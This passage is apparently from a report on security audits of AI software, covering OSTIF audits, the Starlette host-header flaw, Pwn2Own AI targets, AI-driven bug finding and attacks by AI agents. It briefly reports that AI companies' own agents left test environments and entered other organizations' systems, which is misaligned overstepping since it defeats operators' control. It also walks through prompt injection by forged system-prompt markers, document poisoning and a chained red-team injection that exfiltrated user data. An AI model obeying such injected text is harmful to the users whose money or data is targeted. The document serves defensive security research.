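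The auditors then spent four hours reading each project's code, or 100 hours in all, looking especially for the risks on OWASP's list for LLM applications. They found ten AI-specific vulnerabilities and reported them privately to the developers. They publicly describe three kinds of vulnerability without naming the projects.

In one application, a user could write text that the model would treat as the developers' own instructions. The application joined the whole conversation into a single text, with one pair of markers around each user's message and a different pair around the system prompt, which has higher privileges. It did not remove these markers from what users typed. An attacker could therefore send a message built like this:

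1. A harmless greeting, then the marker that closes a user's message.
2. The marker that opens a system prompt, an instruction to talk the victim into sending the attacker money, and the marker that closes a system prompt.
3. The marker that opens a user's message, then more harmless text, so that the application's own closing marker still had something to close.

The model received what looked like two ordinary messages with a system prompt between them. This is a prompt injection, but the mistake behind it is much like the one behind LangGrinch, in which LangChain failed to neutralize its reserved key in other people's data. Developers can fix it by removing or neutralizing the markers in users' text. An attacker could still put instructions in an ordinary message, but those instructions would no longer appear to come from the developers.

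In two of the ten vulnerabilities, the applications fetched data from elsewhere and used it for training or put it in a prompt without checking that it was the data they expected. An attacker who took over the server or repository that held the data could replace it.

The auditors found no checks of signatures, checksums or provenance records in any of the 25 projects, though they may have missed some in the time they had. Ollama, for instance, identifies each model file by a digest calculated from its contents. But a digest gives little protection if it comes from the same server as the file, because an attacker who controls the server can change both.

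In the last example, an application let people upload documents and images and ask a model about them. By adding a harmful file to the collection, the auditors got the model to give dangerous health advice, leave out other files and contradict them. This weakness did not come from any particular line of code. If the insurer's assistant had it, a customer's letter might make the assistant leave out an assessor's report that disagreed with the claim.

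The auditors call this an attacker-controlled hallucination, although the model repeated a bad source rather than inventing anything. They count it as a vulnerability because the application was built to read untrusted files and had no protection against harmful ones. They admit that no available mechanism prevents such attacks. A maintainer who received this report could warn users, but could not fix the problem as they would a missing check.

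### How much could the audit find?

The auditors acknowledge that four hours is very little time for a large program. LangChain was on their list, and its code already contained the LangGrinch flaw, which stayed there until Cyata reported it later in 2025. Finding the flaw meant connecting code in two different places, which would be hard to do in four hours.

Ada Logics' manual reviews produced ten findings in 25 projects. As a rough comparison, *Hack to the Future* reports that OSTIF's other work in 2025 produced 231 findings with security impact in almost 50 open-source projects of many kinds, or nearly five per project. Ada Logics found fewer partly because it counted only AI-specific flaws, but the short reviews probably explain much of the difference.

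Fuzzing was more productive. The auditors wrote fuzz tests for one project in a memory-unsafe language and added it to OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that runs such tests continuously. The tests found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security. That was as many security bugs as the auditors found by reading the code of all 25 projects. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because fuzzers mostly find crashes, some of which may be of little use to an attacker. However, OSS-Fuzz can keep finding bugs after the audit ends.

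Because the auditors focused on AI-specific flaws, their ten findings are weak evidence of how common such flaws are. The auditors give no matching count of conventional flaws from the manual reviews. Only one of the vulnerabilities that these projects had disclosed in the previous two years belonged to a category on OWASP's LLM list, and it was a traditional flaw that could lead to prompt injection, among other things. Ma and colleagues' count of published flaws also suggests that few are AI-specific.

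### What the list left out

Ray was on the list, and attackers exploited it again in 2025. Choosing it took little foresight, because Oligo Security had described the first ShadowRay campaign months before the audit began. Attackers have since exploited Langflow, LiteLLM and SGLang, which were not on the list.

Low star counts do not fully explain these omissions. LibVulnWatch gives SGLang 15,400 stars in mid-2025, and eight of the audited projects had fewer than that a few months earlier. vLLM, which was also missing from the list, had 50,600. Any list of 25 would have left out something important, and the right targets are easy to name afterwards. Still, the four programs that attackers exploited all accept requests over a network, and all either run code for their users or handle secrets that an attacker would want.

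Developers use some of the audited projects, such as Safetensors, Evaluate and PEFT, inside their own programs, and a stranger on the internet normally can't connect to them. Flaws in these libraries could still matter, especially in Safetensors, which many people rely on to load models safely. But GitHub stars show how many developers like a project, which is only loosely related to how an attacker could reach it or what they would gain.

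Exposure to the internet is a more direct measure of risk. Researchers can scan for servers that respond to anyone, as Wiz did with LiteLLM gateways. The counts can be misleading because they include decoys and omit servers on private networks. They also omit software on laptops, which a malicious web page can sometimes reach, as with Ray.

An auditor can also consider what privileges a program has. A fairly simple flaw in a gateway, for instance, can do more damage than a serious one in a chat application that holds no secrets. Scans don't measure this, so someone has to read the documentation and work out what an intruder could reach.

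A project's programming language is easy to check and helps auditors choose a testing method. Code in C or C++ is a good candidate for fuzzing, as llama.cpp's repeated overflows show. But language is a poor way to rank projects by danger. Python prevents most memory errors but not missing permission checks, which caused much of the trouble in Langflow and LiteLLM.

Finally, a flaw in a package spreads to every program that depends on it. Rezilion partly considered this when it compared three of the projects it studied (Auto-GPT, LangChain and GPT-Engineer) with TensorFlow, Node.js and Flutter, which are on an OpenSSF list of critical open-source projects. Choosing targets by their number of dependents favours old, unglamorous packages that AI developers may not know they are using.

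### From vLLM to Starlette

OSTIF's later audit of vLLM led to one of those packages. OSTIF's executive director, Derek Zimmer, offered vLLM's developers a free security review in a post on their forum, *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*. A maintainer welcomed the idea but said the project most needed people to help fix problems. Zimmer replied that OSTIF could help with the backlog too. Alpha-Omega paid for the audit, and the security company X41 D-Sec carried it out.

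X41's reviewer found a way around vLLM's API key. The cause was in Starlette, the web library that vLLM uses. OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) explains the flaw, CVE-2026-48710, which works like this:

1. A web request includes the path of the page it wants, and separately the name of the host it is addressed to. The sender writes both.
2. Starlette joined the host and the path into a full address, then split that address again to get the path. It did not check that the host was a valid name.
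3. If the host contained a character with a special meaning in web addresses, such as a question mark, Starlette split the address in the wrong place and got a different path.
4. A program's security check often used this altered path, while Starlette used the original one to decide which page to deliver. The check could therefore approve a request for something harmless, and the sender would get a protected page.

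vLLM asked for a key only at addresses that began with /v1. By disguising such an address as a different one, an attacker could use the model without a key. vLLM's developers credit X41 in their advisory, which appears in CIRCL's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026). According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48746*, the flaw affected versions from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0.

According to SecWest's *BadHost*, the problem spread so far because Starlette is the basis of FastAPI, which is the basis of most Python software for serving models, running agents and connecting tools. LiteLLM was among the affected programs. The damage depends on what each program protects by checking the path. In the worst cases, an attacker without an account could run code on the server. Operators who put a web server such as nginx in front of these programs have some protection, because by default it rejects the malformed host in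 X41's demonstration.

The reviewer reached Starlette by following vLLM's key check into the code it relied on, which takes more than a four-hour search for items on a list. A ranking of AI projects would not have included Starlette, because it is a general web library. An auditor who started by asking which packages most AI servers share might also have picked it.

Starlette's maintainer fixed the flaw in Starlette 1.0.1. OSTIF points out that thousands of projects would otherwise have had to protect themselves separately. The maintainer could have argued that every program should check its own requests, much as Anthropic did when OX Security criticized its MCP libraries. Operators were slow to install the new version, and more vulnerable services came to light. Concerned about both, OSTIF published further details of the flaw.

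OSTIF also notes that the maintainer was handling many other security reports at the time. In its 2026 update for Alpha-Omega, OSTIF describes a "growing debt of reported vulnerabilities" across open-source software. vLLM's maintainer had made a similar point on the forum. Another audit is of limited use to a project that cannot keep up with its existing reports.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outside researchers who report flaws. The sponsor decides which software qualifies, and the researchers decide where to look within it. A bounty can involve many more people than an audit, but the maintainers or the bounty platform have to sort through every report.

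huntr's *vllm-project / vllm*, a bounty page for vLLM, gives an idea of the work. Of five reports from late March 2026, the page marks three as not applicable and two as duplicates. One of the rejected reports described a jailbreak of a Llama model, which is an attack on the model and would not be vLLM's to fix. The two duplicates both concerned the same unprotected address, through which a stranger could interrupt the service. Five reports are far too few to judge the programme, but somebody had to read all of them, and the page gives a review time of 21 days.

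### Pwn2Own's AI targets

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), part of the security company Trend Micro. ZDI chooses the products and sets a prize for each, and contestants attack them live using zero-days, which are flaws the vendor does not yet know about. Vendors have 90 days to release fixes before ZDI publishes the flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*.

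ZDI added an AI category with six targets to its Berlin contest in May 2025 because AI raised more questions about security than any other technology. The targets were the programs around the models, such as databases and toolkits (Childs, 2025, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category*). To win, contestants had to run their own code; a prompt injection alone was not enough.

For Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, ZDI split the category into four: AI databases, coding agents, local inference and NVIDIA products. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) set narrow rules. An attack on a coding agent had to come from a source such as a malicious web page or repository and exploit an ordinary use of the agent. Attacks that required the user to turn off the agent's protections did not count, nor did jailbreaks unless they crossed a security boundary. For Megatron Bridge, an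 NVIDIA tool that converts models between formats, ZDI also ruled out pickle flaws and anything that needed trust_remote_code. Those dangers were already well known, so ZDI would have learned little by paying for them.

Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that contestants attempted ten of 13 possible AI targets. The table shows some of the first day's successful attacks, as listed in Childs's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026).

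| Target | What it is | What the contestant used | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Gives containers access to GPUs | One flaw of an undisclosed type | $50,000 |
| LiteLLM | Gateway | Three flaws, including server-side request forgery and code injection | $40,000 |
| LM Studio | Runs models on a user's computer | Five flaws, including the same two types | $40,000 |
| OpenAI Codex | Coding agent | Failure to neutralize control characters | $40,000 |
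| Megatron Bridge | Converts models | An allow-list that allowed too much | $20,000 |
| Chroma | Database for AI applications | An integer overflow and a race condition, in which events happen in an unexpected order | $20,000 |

All the types of flaw that ZDI named also occur in ordinary software, partly because the rules excluded most attacks on the models themselves. Ada Logics searched for AI-specific flaws and ZDI paid for code execution. Each got what it was looking for, so neither result shows whether AI-specific or ordinary flaws are more common.

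The contest gives better evidence that a skilled attacker can break into these products, because contestants must demonstrate a working attack on the latest version. A static analysis tool can report a flaw that nobody could exploit. Contestants broke into LiteLLM and LM Studio, neither of which was on Ada Logics' list, on the first day.

Prizes and timing also influence which products people attack. Trend Micro notes that Ollama is a less attractive contest target because its developers update it so often. An attack that took weeks to develop might fail on the newest version. One team still broke into Ollama using two flaws, one of which the developers knew about but had not fixed. Many Ollama servers on the internet already let strangers use their models, but this attack would have given an intruder control of the whole machine.

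Different teams often found the same flaws. ZDI calls this a collision and pays less for it. Four teams attacked Claude Code, and Trend Micro describes their flaws as similar. Childs lists two attacks on Claude Code from the last day. Both succeeded on stage but used flaws that were already known. The frequent collisions could mean that few easy flaws are left, or that the teams search in the same places.

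Trend Micro traces the problems in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to similar causes. The agents rely on older developer tools with powerful features that become dangerous when an agent uses them. They also ask users to approve risky actions that the users may not be able to judge. Fixing each reported flaw without addressing these causes will probably leave similar flaws in place.

ZDI paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days across all categories at the Berlin contest. The largest prize on the last day was $200,000 for an attack on VMware's server software, four times the largest prize for an AI product on the first day. Despite the lower prizes for AI products, the contest ran out of places for the first time in its 19-year history, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026).

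ZDI brought back AI infrastructure and coding agents as targets for its October 2026 contest in Ireland but restricted who could enter. Contestants needed to have earned at least $15,000 from ZDI, although it accepted up to ten newcomers at its discretion, and the contest was capped at 80 entries (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*). These limits make the event manageable, but they also favour people who became known for attacking phones, browsers and other older targets.

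*Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the contestants found 32 zero-days on the first day. *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) gives a final total of 98, for which ZDI paid $1,262,000. That is twice as many flaws as in Berlin for slightly less money, but the total includes flaws in phones, printers and smart home devices, so it does not show whether AI products had become easier to attack.

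## Audits and attacks carried out by AI models, from 2025

Human auditors and contestants have examined only a small part of AI software closely. Since 2025, AI models have been able to do much of this work unsupervised. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) traced this change through published results on real software. By October 2025, AI agents had found flaws, proved they were real and patched them without human help. A year later, models that anyone can download could find and confirm flaws about as accurately as experts.

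### From reading code to reporting a flaw

Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, used general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI to audit operating systems, device drivers, firmware and web applications. None of these targets was AI software, but an audit of the insurer's document assistant could follow much the same steps:

1. Choose the code. An agent maps the program's parts, the places where outside data enters and the libraries it uses.
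2. Build a threat model, which describes who might attack the program and what they could reach. For the insurer, this would again point to the code that opens letters.
3. Propose a flaw. The agent makes a specific guess, for example that a letter with a false page count would make the program write outside its memory.
4. Test the guess. The agent creates such a letter and opens it in a copy of the program. If nothing goes wrong, it revises the guess or drops it.
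5. Remove duplicates, because many crashes can have the same cause.
6. Report the flaw to the developers, with the test and ideally a patch.

Bajaj and colleagues found about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, and more than 20 of the bugs have CVEs so far. One bug had been in the kernel for over four years. When Linux sends the same data over several network connections, it makes a copy for every connection except the last, which gets the original, and then releases the original's memory. If someone added a connection at the wrong moment, the new connection became the last one, and the kernel used memory it had already released.

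A fuzzer had tested Linux throughout those four years without finding this flaw. The flaw caused a crash only when two separate operations overlapped almost perfectly, and until they did, the fuzzer got no feedback showing that it was close. The agent worked out which functions were involved and aimed a fuzzer at them. Tracing the crash to its cause then took several hours, and the team's fix changed one line. The agent spent two days failing to get past one of Linux's defences, and it took a human expert to turn the flaw into a working attack.

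Bajaj and colleagues give no overall false-positive rate, but they describe many false alarms. Most of the flaws agents proposed in Windows drivers were not real. Agents also reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications, each with a test they had run on a local copy. Another round of checks by agents halved the list, but people still found many false positives.

A successful test shows what a program does, but not whether its developers intended it. One agent reported that a user could see another user's data through an outside application, but both were supposed to see the same data. Another found a way to expose cloud passwords, but only a developer who already had access to the organization's accounts could use it. Anthropic has since released newer versions of the Claude models used in these tests, which would probably make fewer such mistakes.

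### AgentLens

Flaws in agents often involve several components, such as a tool that reads a document, a model that plans a change and another tool that edits files. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, describe an auditing tool that looks for these chains:

1. AgentLens reads the agent's source code and maps its components and the connections between them.
2. It marks possible weaknesses on the map, using public vulnerability databases and its own scan with Claude Code. It also marks the agent's defences.
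3. It finds paths from places where an outsider's text can enter to dangerous operations, such as running a command. It drops paths contained in longer ones and keeps only one of any group with the same start, end and weaknesses.
4. A language model writes a test for each path and places it in a realistic conversation of up to five turns.
5. AgentLens runs the conversation with the agent's defences switched on and checks whether the agent broke a security rule that the researchers had set beforehand. Security experts then review the findings.

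If an auditor cannot afford to test every path, AgentLens ranks them by the score

Priority(p) = 0.7 × V(p) / V_max − 0.3 × L(p) / L_max

where V(p) is the combined severity of the weaknesses on path p, L(p) is the path's length, and V_max and L_max are the highest values for any path. A path with the highest severity and half the greatest length would score 0.55. Longer paths score lower because they are harder to complete. Lv and colleagues tested every path, so the score did not affect their results for five popular coding agents:

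| Agent | Lines of code | Paths tested | Confirmed flaws | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 38,246 | 19 | 8 | 51 |
| MetaGPT | 89,012 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Goose | 106,905 | 12 | 12 | 52 |
| Cline | 193,577 | 16 | 8 | 38 |
| Roo-Code | 385,891 | 11 | 10 | 35 |

Of the 70 paths, 44 (63%) led to a confirmed flaw. The other 26 do not count as false alarms, because AgentLens reports a flaw only after triggering it. In a separate test on 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, another open-source agent, AgentLens found 15 and raised no false alarms, though 20 flaws are too few to establish a reliable false-positive rate. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that AgentLens uses, found at most two of the 20 on its own, so the mapping and testing helped.

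An audit took 40 minutes on average, compared with four hours for Ada Logics' reviewers to read each project's code, but the two teams counted different things. Twelve of AgentLens's findings have CVEs. Some are conventional, such as a tool that could change files outside the project's folder. In others, text in a project's documentation causes the agent to write insecure code. A maintainer could object that this is ordinary prompt injection, which no patch to the agent would fully prevent.

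Few researchers have published model-run audits of AI frameworks or inference servers. In Lv and colleagues' tests on Langflow, AgentLens found 11 confirmed flaws, AgentFuzz found three and Agent Audit found none. AgentFuzz sends one message at a time, so it can miss flaws that take several turns to reach. Agent Audit reported dummy passwords in test files as real ones. The closest comparison for vLLM and SGLang is GRIEF, a fuzzer that does not use a model to read the code.

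### How Apache prepared its projects

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many widely used open-source projects, scanned 230 code repositories in three days in August 2026. It used Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and Anthropic donated the computing capacity. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* gives two reasons for the scans. People from Alpha-Omega had scanned two Apache projects and got unusually specific and useful results. Strangers were also sending projects a growing number of AI-generated reports, many of them worthless, so the foundation preferred to run the scans itself, on the projects' own terms.

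Most of the preparation went into threat models. The committees that run 75 projects, with more than 180 repositories in total, wrote down which parts mattered most, who counted as trusted and which risks operators had to handle. The foundation's security team checked each threat model against the code. Scans that used a checked threat model cost about a fifth less, because the AI model did not have to rediscover deliberate design decisions.

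The threat models also filtered out reports about behaviour that maintainers had already decided to accept. Many disputes over AI software concern such behaviour, including PyTorch's open network feature and MCP's start-up commands. But a threat model can hide a real danger if its assumptions are wrong. Ray's developers assumed that only trusted people could reach a cluster, so a scan based on that assumption would have ignored the open job interface that attackers used in ShadowRay.

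The Apache Software Foundation sent sensitive findings to each project's private security list, and the project's committee decided what to fix and when. Each finding came with a draft patch that had gone through a separate review. The reports listed the most urgent problems first, based on how people use the software, so a severe flaw in code that nobody can reach would rank lower. The foundation says there were few false positives but gives no figures, which makes the scans hard to compare with other audits.

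### Project Glasswing's totals

Anthropic gave Apache access to the model through Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026 to secure important software before attackers could use similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for that work, as of November 2:

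| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw, so the top figure is not a count of vulnerabilities. The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but that includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decline to fix. The programme prioritises severe flaws, so the rate could be quite different for the 31,590 unreviewed candidates.

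Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report every confirmed flaw, so some have not reached maintainers. The reported total includes more than 3,200 findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. Lbath and colleagues calculate that maintainers had fixed 25% of the reviewed reports and 5% of the direct ones.

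The firms agreed with Claude's severity rating 88% of the time, but they agreed on only 170 of the 302 flaws it rated critical. They lowered most of the others to high. Anthropic says the ratings differed because the firms know more about how each project judges severity.

In June, the security writer Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches, and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report, so anyone can check the details against it once they are released. But a fingerprint does not show that a flaw is real, so until then outsiders have to trust Anthropic and the firms it works with.

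*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws in May, of which 97 (6%) had patches. By November, the share with patches had doubled to 12%, but the number without patches had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Five months into the project, VulnCheck calculated that only 0.8% of the findings had fixes. That figure counts every candidate, including many that nobody had checked, so it mostly reflects a shortage of people to review them.

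Anthropic's public lists of CVEs and advisories from this work include no flaws in AI frameworks or inference servers. This is weak evidence about such software, because fewer than half of the programme's 230 CVE records were public. The lists do include flaws in programs that AI systems rely on: three in ClamAV, which Hugging Face uses to scan uploaded models, and one each in nginx and runc, a program that starts containers.

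### The effect on maintainers

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 published CVE records from January to October 2026, more than twice the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly figure almost quadrupled during 2026, reaching 16,949 in October. The share of records rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026.

AI probably accounts for part of this growth, but nobody knows how much. Only 2,290 of the records from 2026, less than 3%, name an AI system as the finder, though most records do not mention any tool. 70% of the credits went to people or groups who had never received one before, which would make sense if AI had made flaws easier to find.

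The quality of reports varies widely. About 5% of the reports that curl, a data transfer program, received in 2025 were valid, while wolfSSL, an encryption library, confirmed 97% of its reports. In 2026, curl's maintainer described many high-quality reports, mostly about low- or medium-severity flaws. With better reports, maintainers spend less time investigating flaws that don't exist, but they still have to fix the real ones. Anthropic said in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

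Patching does not appear to have slowed for the flaws that get fixed. In a sample of Zero Day Initiative advisories, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google fixed flaws in its Chrome browser in 16 to 26 days when the report credited an AI system, faster than it did for other outside reports. But these medians leave out flaws that nobody has fixed, so a growing backlog would not necessarily affect them. The latest quarter in the Zero Day Initiative data has the highest median, 148 days, although it covers only 28 fixes.

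Maintainers had fixed 94% of the flaws reported by Big Sleep, a Google agent that has sent only 87 reports, but 24% of the 2,118 reported by Patch the Planet, a programme that reports flaws in bulk. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and the age of their reports, so the number of reports may not explain the gap. Fixes were also slow before language models were finding many flaws. Of the kernel bugs that an automated fuzzing service reported between 2019 and 2023, maintainers fixed only about a quarter within 90 days.

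Lbath and colleagues want funders and bounty programmes to spend more on reviewing reports, writing patches and adapting them to older versions, and less on finding further flaws. This is their untested inference, but vLLM's maintainer also told OSTIF about needing help with fixes. Companies that donate model time for scanning could also pay people to deal with the results.

### Who gains from cheap discovery?

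Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage over time. A company can scan its own code before releasing it and remove flaws that attackers could otherwise use. Some evidence supports this view. Lbath and colleagues found that vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software in 2026 as in 2025, while records from outside researchers and bounty programmes rose 1.6 times. Three vendors that scanned their own code released many times more fixes than before.

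There is no sign yet that the supply of flaws in existing code is running out. Where researchers could date the code, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in late 2026 as in 2025. Some people also expect the surge to end once models have checked the existing code, which would require the supply of flaws to be fairly limited.

Those who think patching cannot keep up point to the thousands of reports without fixes. A fix also protects nobody until people install it, and attackers can use it to locate the flaw. In tests, Claude Mythos Preview turned public browser patches into working attacks within hours. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organizations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025.

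AI models make flaws easier to find, so it is also harder to keep a flaw secret while developers fix it. Finders usually give developers about 90 days before publishing a flaw, assuming nobody else will find it in the meantime. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

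Defenders seem to benefit most when the same organization finds the flaw, fixes it and controls the updates, as Google does with Chrome. But volunteers maintain many AI projects, and operators install software such as Langflow, Ray or LiteLLM on their own servers and update it when they choose. Finding flaws faster could leave these operators less secure for a while, unless they also update faster.

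### Attackers' agents

ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX directs AI agents to carry it out, using a model from an outside provider. Its developer released it in July 2026. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers were using it by August, and some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. One campaign against South Korean financial institutions took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies are still available.

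Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described how attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for secrets that let applications log in to companies' systems. Agents then used the stolen secrets to act inside those companies' accounts. Anyone who publishes an AI application's code with such a secret in it faces the same danger, even if the code has no flaw. Later in November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) listed six groups, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, that had used the program mainly to speed up their existing methods.

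Such attacks have targeted AI companies, among others. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, write that Wiz had earlier linked nine incidents at AI developer platforms to a wider trend of attacks by agents. They also report "explosive growth" in successful attacks by agents during November. Wiz sells protection against these attacks, but the FBI also describes rapid adoption. AI companies have also disclosed that their own agents left test environments and entered other organizations' systems, as Lbath and colleagues note.

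Lbath and colleagues found no clear change in how soon attacks follow the publication of a flaw. Among flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median time to listing was two to five days in every year since 2022. But their 2026 data cover only flaws published up to mid-July, before the attacks with ARTEX began, so these figures provide little evidence about the effect of agents since then.

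AI agents can also exploit old flaws. *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* (Riley, 2026), published in July, describes an AI agent attacking an organization through its Langflow server. (In a ransomware attack, criminals block access to data and demand payment.) SecurityWeek's *Agentic AI Used to Conduct Ransomware Attack via Langflow* credits Sysdig with discovering the attack and says the agent got in through CVE-2025-3248, the missing login on Langflow's code check. Installing the 2025 update would have fixed this flaw.

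## How the findings compare with research on attacks against models

So far, most of the flaws have been in the software around the model, but academic researchers have mainly studied the model itself. They have written thousands of papers on attacks that need no software bug, so the early work by Stevens's and Xiao's teams on memory errors was unusual. Researchers in the two areas assume different attackers, and their findings give different impressions of where the danger lies.

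### The attacker that researchers assume

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, identified the six most studied attacks and the access each requires. They then asked 271 people who work with AI whether outsiders had that access to one of their systems.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Access needed | Systems that allow it |
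|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data to make the model less accurate | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers a chosen output | Training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion | Changes an input so that the model misclassifies it | Inputs, and sometimes the weights | 34.6%, or 4.1% if the attack needs the weights |
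| Model stealing | Copies the model by collecting its answers | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Works out a general property of the training data | Weights | At most 7.7% |

Evasion produces adversarial examples, such as an altered photo that a classifier mislabels. In the white-box version, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate a gradient, which shows whether lightening or darkening each pixel would push the model towards a wrong answer. The attacker adjusts the pixels slightly in those directions and repeats until the label changes. In the black-box version, the attacker has only the model's answers to learn from.

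Researchers often assume that attackers have a moderate amount of access, which is rare in practice. The attacks in eight of 11 black-box evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of the participants set a query limit in that range. Most of the others allowed no queries, fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. Similarly, 13 of 16 poisoning papers assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of the participants took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it.

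The true percentages may be somewhat higher, because a quarter of the participants skipped at least one question about access. The survey also dates from 2023 and left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Jailbreaks and prompt injections need much less access than most attacks in the table. Anyone who can send text to a language model can attempt a jailbreak, and anyone who can send an email that an assistant will read can attempt a prompt injection.

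### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* that attackers prefer methods that take less effort than computing gradients. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks and 63% used images, while only 20% included experiments on real systems.

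In a real system, the model is often one defence among several. Facebook's spam filter first looks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity. It examines the content of a post only after these checks, and this is the step researchers usually attack. A spammer whose post disappears does not know which layer caught it, so they cannot easily use the result to improve the next attempt.

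To find out what attackers do, the researchers studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these and found 100 that someone might have designed to fool it. The techniques included changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23), cropping the logo or other images (20) and leaving out both the name and the logo (six), none of which requires computing a gradient.

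Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove how these pages were made. Their sample is also a weakness, because they looked only at pages the detector classified with low confidence, while a successful adversarial example would probably make it classify the page as harmless with high confidence. They also found few relevant reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, but victims may never notice such attacks.

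Their point about cost is more convincing. Researchers often measure an attack by the number of queries it needs. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team of two used 320 queries and finished on day 42. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries but finished on day 12. A criminal who pays for labour might prefer the second approach. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want researchers to consider the whole system and the attacker's costs. They also want more cooperation with companies and a culture in which people can publish their code without fear of blame.

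Later work supports parts of this argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detection systems, whose models outsiders normally cannot query. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks with success rates above 95% in research papers work less well on real cloud services, partly because researchers make mistakes that inflate their results.

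A model can still be vulnerable when an attacker has no access to its gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a gradient-based attack on a real detector and notes that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best ones. In that case the gradient mainly saves time, and a patient attacker could exploit the same weakness without it.

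### Microsoft's tests of 100 products

Microsoft's red team attacks the company's own AI products to find weaknesses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 of the team's operations up to October 2024. It reports that simple techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that could read images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the instructions appeared as words in a picture.

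Many of the team's attacks combined several weaknesses. One went as follows:

1. The team used prompt injections in a language for which little training text exists to discover the names of the application's internal Python functions.
2. Using another injection, placed in content that the model read, they made it write a script that called those functions.
3. They ran the script, which sent out users' private data.

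Another attack was entirely conventional. A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, that had a server-side request forgery flaw. An attacker could upload a malicious video to make the server contact addresses inside the company's network. The developers updated FFmpeg and blocked its network access.

The team concluded that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones. More capable models can also be easier to attack in some ways. A large model may decode hidden instructions that a small model cannot, and a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's.

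Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say how many of their findings were conventional and how many depended on the model. Their cases show that both kinds occur in commercial products, but not which is more common. Researchers have used public records of vulnerabilities to study that question.

### One set of advisories, two conclusions

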